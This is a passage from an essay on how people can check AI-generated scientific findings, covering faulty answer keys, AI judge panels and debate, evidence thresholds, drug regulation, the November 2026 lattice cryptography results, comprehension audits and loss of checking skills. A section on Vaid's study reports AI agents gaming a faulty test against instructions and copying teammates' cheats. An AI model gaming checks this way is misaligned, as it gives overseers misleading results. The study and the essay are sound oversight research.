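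Elasky and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues' finding that weak supervision can bring out abilities in a stronger model. Whether this works on a given task depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the students mislabel 200 of 1,000 powders at random, no rule predicts the errors, so the correct rule still fits the labels best. But if all 200 are disordered compounds that the students mistake for new ones, a rule that calls disordered compounds new fits the labels perfectly, and a capable model can learn it.

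Important mistakes in science are often systematic. For example, the A-Lab's analysis started from predicted structures in a database of ordered crystals. A model trained on such an analysis could learn to reproduce its errors very well, and the measure would detect this only if somebody had correct labels to compute the ceiling.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

Researchers usually take the correct labels from experts, but experts are no longer always more reliable than the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer was a number or set of numbers that was hard to guess, and the researchers marked only the final answer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

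Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists fixed these errors, those answers all matched the corrected solutions.

If the original answer key had been wrong on four problems, Astra would have scored 45 out of 50, and a model that made the same four mistakes as the specialists would have scored higher than it deserved. Training on that key would have rewarded the mistakes. This is the same problem as with human approval, even though the people here were world experts.

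The disagreements also helped the experts identify which calculations to recheck. They could then resolve each disagreement by argument, since a calculation contains all the evidence needed to correct it. But if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the calculation. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because some of the specialists had used AI tools to prepare their solutions.

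### Judging which research is worth doing

A choice of research question is harder to grade than a calculation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals.

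The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other experienced researchers. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' scores were indistinguishable from it. Fable 5 reached 60 percent only at its maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48 percent at low effort.

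The models made some identifiable mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The 77 percent comes from unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. This was a reasonable way to find a signal. But across all the proposals that researchers scored for the same prompt, their first judgments agreed with those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, so on most pairs the experts had no shared view for a model to match.

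The test also does not show which proposal would have led to better research. A model could score badly because it has poor judgment, or because it disagrees with the researchers and is right, as Astra was about physics. Poor judgment is more likely, because some of the mistakes depend on the order of the proposals. But finding out who is right would require carrying out both proposals, since nobody can correct this answer key by rechecking a calculation.

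Laboratories that let systems like Robin rank their ideas already face this problem, and the results on proposals give little reason to leave the ranking to a language model.

### Why more AI reviewers may not help

How much it helps to use several unreliable AI judges instead of one depends on how often they make the same mistakes, and AI agents strongly influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. When teammates could read each other's work, 94 percent of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

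Some agents copied the cheat even after it was rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the team's record nearly always labeled the cheat as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it in the record cheated too. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These experiments show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on what it has read from other agents, even when its instructions and weights stay the same. They don't show that AI reviewers share errors, because these agents were doing the work, not reviewing it, and the one AI reviewer did its job well. But if five reviewers read one another's verdicts before giving their own, a laboratory can't count the verdicts as five separate checks.

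When Carro and colleagues used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, increasing the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the judges voted or discussed the debate. In discussions among three judges, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the others. When the researchers required agreement, the minority judge gave in 54 percent of the time.

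In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent. The setting was artificial, because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs and others true ones. Still, the results suggest that choosing different models matters more than adding copies.

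Groups of people did better when they voted without discussion. Their accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate afterwards, but this did not improve accuracy. A laboratory that wants several opinions on an AI finding should therefore collect them before the reviewers see each other's answers. If the reviewers are AI systems, it should also use different models, although models trained on much the same literature may still share its errors.

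### Disputes that need a new measurement

Argument can settle a scientific dispute when the deciding evidence already exists and someone can show it to the judge. If a model claims that a compound is new, an opponent can refute the claim with one old paper, as happened with MatterGen's oxide and the report from 1971. An opponent can also point to a wrong sign in a proof, or to code that lets a model see the test answers. Such mistakes may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points them out.

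Claims that something is absent are harder to settle. If the opponent finds no earlier report of a compound, it may have missed one, or another laboratory may have made the compound and not published. Some disputes are partly about definitions, like the one over whether a disordered powder counted as a success for the A-Lab. A debate could show this, but the judge would then have to choose a definition, which is not a matter of fact.

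Debate can't settle a question if nobody has collected the data needed to answer it. For example, one A-Lab scan started at 10 degrees, just above the angle of the peak that would have decided the matter, so two debaters couldn't resolve it by arguing about the scan. Similarly, past climate data can't show which of two emulators is right if both fit the data. In the theorems about debate, the judge can look up any part of the existing data, but not data that are missing.

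Debate could still help by identifying which measurement would settle the question. If each side has to state what it expects to see, the judge learns where their predictions differ and can order a new scan that starts at 5 degrees. For a drug, the decisive measurement may be a trial lasting years, but the debate can at least show that the trial is needed.

For this to work, judges must be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. If they have to choose between two accounts of a scan that starts at 10 degrees, and the scan lacks the data to decide between them, they can only pick the one that is argued better. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges always had to pick one of two statements, but they also reported how confident they were. Keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 would have raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but only about 28 percent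 of the judgments would have remained. Every question already had a known answer, so the experiments did not test whether people notice when nobody has the evidence to answer.

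## Who decides that a finding nobody understands is safe to act on?

Evidence that is strong enough for a laboratory to test a compound suggested by an AI system may be too weak for a government to give that compound to a whole population, because the laboratory risks a few thousand dollars and the government risks lives.

### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, while doing nothing changes nothing. If the claim has a probability p of being true, acting gains pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

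p > L / (L + B)

Say a laboratory test costs $2,000, and a compound that works would be worth $200,000 to the project. The test is worth running if the compound's chance of working is above 2,000 / 200,000, or 1 percent, so the laboratory should test even very doubtful ideas if it has room for them.

Now suppose an AI system designs a microbe to kill a crop pest, and nobody could recall it after release. If it works as predicted, it saves farmers $50 million. If it also attacks crops, it does $5 billion of damage. The threshold for releasing it is a 5,000 / 5,050, or 99 percent, chance that it works as predicted. A track record alone would justify that much confidence only after about 300 similar releases without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for random audits.

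The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. If the government is 99.5 percent sure the microbe is safe, releasing it gains about $25 million on average. The 0.5 percent chance of losing $5 billion lowers that average by $25 million, so a greenhouse trial that reliably caught the problem would be worth paying for even if it cost $20 million, provided the delay did little harm. For a patient with a fatal disease, delay is a serious loss, and the threshold for trying a drug is much lower.

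B and L may also fall on different people. The company that sells the microbe would get much of the gain, while farmers who never bought it could lose their crops. That is a good reason not to let the company decide alone, however well it understands its own system.

### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging what is at stake. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

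Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and whoever has to act can apply a threshold. One finding may serve many purposes, and the scientist can't know how much harm a mistake would do in each. AlphaFold's confidence scores work roughly like this, since each user can decide how high a score to require.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and must have decided at some point to stop checking. Heather Douglas's stronger objection, made in 2000, is that judgments about stakes enter long before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumors. Counting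 the borderline cases as tumors risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a poison. Someone who sees only the final figure can't tell which choice the pathologists made.

Opaque models make this harder to see. Suppose dermatologists label every doubtful mole as cancerous, to be safe, and a network learns from their labels. When it gives a mole a 30 percent chance of being cancerous, that number already includes the dermatologists' caution. A doctor who adds her own counts that caution twice. Jeffrey is right that the person who bears the consequences should usually set the threshold, but that person also needs to know how whoever prepared the data handled the doubtful cases. If an AI agent prepared it, the agent's logs may be the only record of how it did so.

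### What drug regulators require

Drug regulators have long approved drugs that nobody fully understands. Since 1962, US law has required a company to show through well-controlled studies that a drug works, but it doesn't require the company to explain how. If the mechanism is unknown, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the label to say so.

Drug trials proceed in stages. A few people take the drug first, mainly to test its safety, then a few hundred patients, then often thousands. Each stage puts more people at risk, but only after the previous one has given some reason to think the risk is acceptable. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful large trials, though it can accept one with supporting evidence. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help in one trial, and about one chance in 1,600 of doing so in two. Rentosertib,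 whose target and molecule came from AI, has to pass the same kind of trials as any other drug.

Knowing the mechanism can still help doctors anticipate side effects and identify drugs that patients shouldn't combine. Without it, they depend more on watching what happens after approval, when far more people take the drug than took it in the trials. This works because doctors can stop prescribing a drug, whereas nobody could stop using the microbe.

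The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI models that supply part of the evidence about a drug. It asks a company to state what question the model will help answer and exactly how the company will use the output. The company then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans tests to suit that risk, carries them out, and reports whether the model is good enough for that use.

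One of the guidance's examples uses the same reasoning as the threshold, but without numbers. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to identify trial participants at low risk, who could go home instead of staying in the hospital for observation. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. If a doctor also examined each participant, the model would have less influence and the company would need less evidence to justify using it.

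The guidance doesn't specify how accurate a model must be or require anyone to understand how it works. It also excludes AI used to discover drugs, which is sensible because trials will test any drug that a model proposes.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Cryptographers had to make a similar judgment in November 2026, with much less time. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. Their grids have a repeating structure, which makes the systems more efficient but might also help an attacker.

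An internal Claude model found a way to exploit that structure. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later. One describes a quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

The papers came with Lean proofs, but Anthropic said that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

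Even a perfectly checked theorem did not tell anyone whether the standards were safe. For structures of a fixed rank, the number of steps in the attack grows as

n^(c · log n)

where n is the size of each structured piece and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Both standards use n = 256, whose logarithm in base 2 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ or 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Somebody had to estimate the actual cost.

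The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are impractical though they need vastly less computation. The panel used AI models to help make its estimate, so the human judgment also rested partly on AI. But if the estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion, the attack would still need more than 2⁹²⁰ operations. A more serious worry is that somebody will find a better attack. The panel expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever matter in practice.

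Its advice makes sense whichever way that turns out. Organizations should keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. They should use the highest security level they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Quick replacement makes a wrong choice less harmful, which lowers L and therefore the evidence needed to act now.

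It is even better to find a weakness before anybody depends on the scheme. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but affected no working system.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organizations to speed up the move. It gave no technical reasons. CIRG did, but it has no power over the standards and notes that its members serve in a personal capacity. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards. He therefore has a stake in the verdict, but people who know a system well enough to judge an attack on it have often helped build it.

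### When the finding is secret

In the same week, officials asked the public to act on findings that outsiders couldn't examine. US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The companies did not name the affected systems.

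Engineers tried to infer the secret weaknesses from the official advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also found the lattice paper reassuring, because it suggests that AI companies had attacked the new standards and that the paper's result was the best they could do. That inference is weaker if companies withhold their most serious findings, though Anthropic and OpenAI say the secret weaknesses don't affect the new standards. Such inferences would be much safer if companies reported which systems resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them, as CIRG requests.

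There is a good reason to keep an attack secret. Publishing it before people have changed their systems could cause the harm that the warning is meant to prevent. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that silence can also cause harm, because people who don't know how serious the problem is may panic, and a rushed change of encryption can shut down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

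This seems right. Organizations already had good reasons to switch, so they could decide what to do without seeing the findings, but they needed to know how fast to do it. A panel could read a secret result and publish only its view of the urgency, much as CIRG read the lattice papers before their release.

### Testing as the bottleneck

CIRG had two weeks to assess four papers. At that rate, one panel would need about seven years to assess the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in a day.

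Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how AI agents have made ideas plentiful across science, while testing them is still slow and expensive. One of its examples is the search for a drug against liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, picked two existing drugs from his own reading, and the AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, but it can clearly suggest drugs worth testing.

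The threshold formula needs a correction when the laboratory has more good ideas than it can test. An idea with a 5 percent chance of being right easily clears the laboratory's 1 percent threshold. But if the laboratory can run only 50 tests a month and has 50 ideas with a 20 percent chance, testing the weaker idea means giving up a better one. The cutoff then depends on how many tests the laboratory can run, and whoever ranks the ideas largely decides what gets discovered.

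Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more experimental facilities, including automated laboratories, and to let more researchers use them. It also wants scientists to have wide access to AI agents, which Google makes. More laboratories would help, but the company concedes that automated ones suit only some fields and that cells take time to grow. More laboratories also wouldn't have settled the A-Lab dispute, which was about how to interpret what the robots had made.

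### Proposals for rationing attention

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels of review for when people can't check everything. Software would check every result for consistency and basic statistical errors. People would inspect a random sample and anything the software flagged, and they would fully review high-stakes claims. Mo presents this as an untested starting point.

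The general idea follows from the threshold, but somebody has to judge the stakes in advance, which can be hard. A predicted protein structure might end up in a student's essay or in the design of a drug. It would be safer to repeat the review whenever somebody puts a finding to a riskier use. Mo also suggests calling in a person when an agent's confidence drops, but this would miss cases where the agent is confidently wrong. Checking agents less in fields where they have done well, which Mo also suggests, is reasonable only while the new cases resemble the old ones.

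Pal and Mueller (2026) tried a version of this sorting in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. Their tool maps papers by topic, novelty, review score and common faults to help people choose which to read. They tried it on 103 papers by FARS, an AI scientist that wrote one about every two and a half hours. About three quarters of the papers had middling scores between 5 and 6, so the scores did little to separate them. An automated reviewer produced both the scores and the lists of faults, so a mistake it overlooked would not make a paper stand out. The tool does not check whether any claim is true.

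Reporting checklists are easier to introduce. Mo wants papers to state which model and settings the researchers used, what the AI did, and who verified each part. Google DeepMind suggests short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main ideas. Experience with older checklists is discouraging. In a randomized trial published in 2019, editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* required some researchers submitting animal studies to fill in a standard checklist. No paper fully complied with the guidelines, with or without that requirement. Someone probably needs to verify the answers, and even honest answers can't reveal a data leak that the researchers haven't noticed.

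### Making staff explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for the research rather than the paper. Independent experts choose a piece of AI-assisted research at an AI company and study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people must explain the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

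The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding. If the staff responsible for a quarter of all projects didn't understand them, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such project, since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If the share were 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits.

Nobody is required to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can. By the same standard, a team could pass an audit on the Riemann proof without understanding the proof, if they could explain how they ran Claude, what Lean checked and how they chose the formal statement. This standard is sensible because it requires people to understand the reasons for relying on a result, which they can do even when they cannot understand the result itself.

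No company has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit their grading rules are immature. Auditors would also find it hard to stay independent, because few companies do this kind of work and an auditor might depend on one of them for income.

Their evidence that understanding is declining is indirect. They counted the comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell by 64 percent for code with signs of AI use and by 54 percent for other code. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the code may also contain fewer obvious mistakes, or software may catch them first. The audits could help show which explanation is right.

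### Public stores of findings

A public collection could keep findings from getting lost in a mass of output, which is part of Carter's fear about the legibility problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is an early example. It shows statements from mathematical papers next to their Lean versions, and the Lean kernel has checked the proofs. A notice warns that people still need to verify that each pair matches.

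That warning matters because a store can make an unchecked claim look settled. Showing the two versions side by side is a good design, since a mathematician can check the one pair she needs. Stores in other fields could show what kind of test each finding has passed and for which uses.

### Losing the skill to check

All these arrangements depend on people who can recognize a mistake, but automation can take away the practice they need to learn how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate routine work and leave operators to handle rare emergencies. Emergencies demand the most skill, but operators who no longer do the routine work have little chance to develop or maintain it.

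da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, expect the same in automated laboratories. Today's senior chemists spent years handling instruments, so they have a sense of when a reading looks wrong. A student whose experiments are all run by robots may never acquire it. This is an opinion piece, but there is some evidence from other work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster.

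Experienced people may lose skills too. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload.

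Google DeepMind suggests that graduate students spend part of their training without AI agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems by themselves. Bainbridge recommended that operators run the machinery by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A good exercise for scientists would be to look for errors planted in AI-generated results. Because the planted errors would be on record, supervisors could measure whether they and their students were getting worse at finding them.
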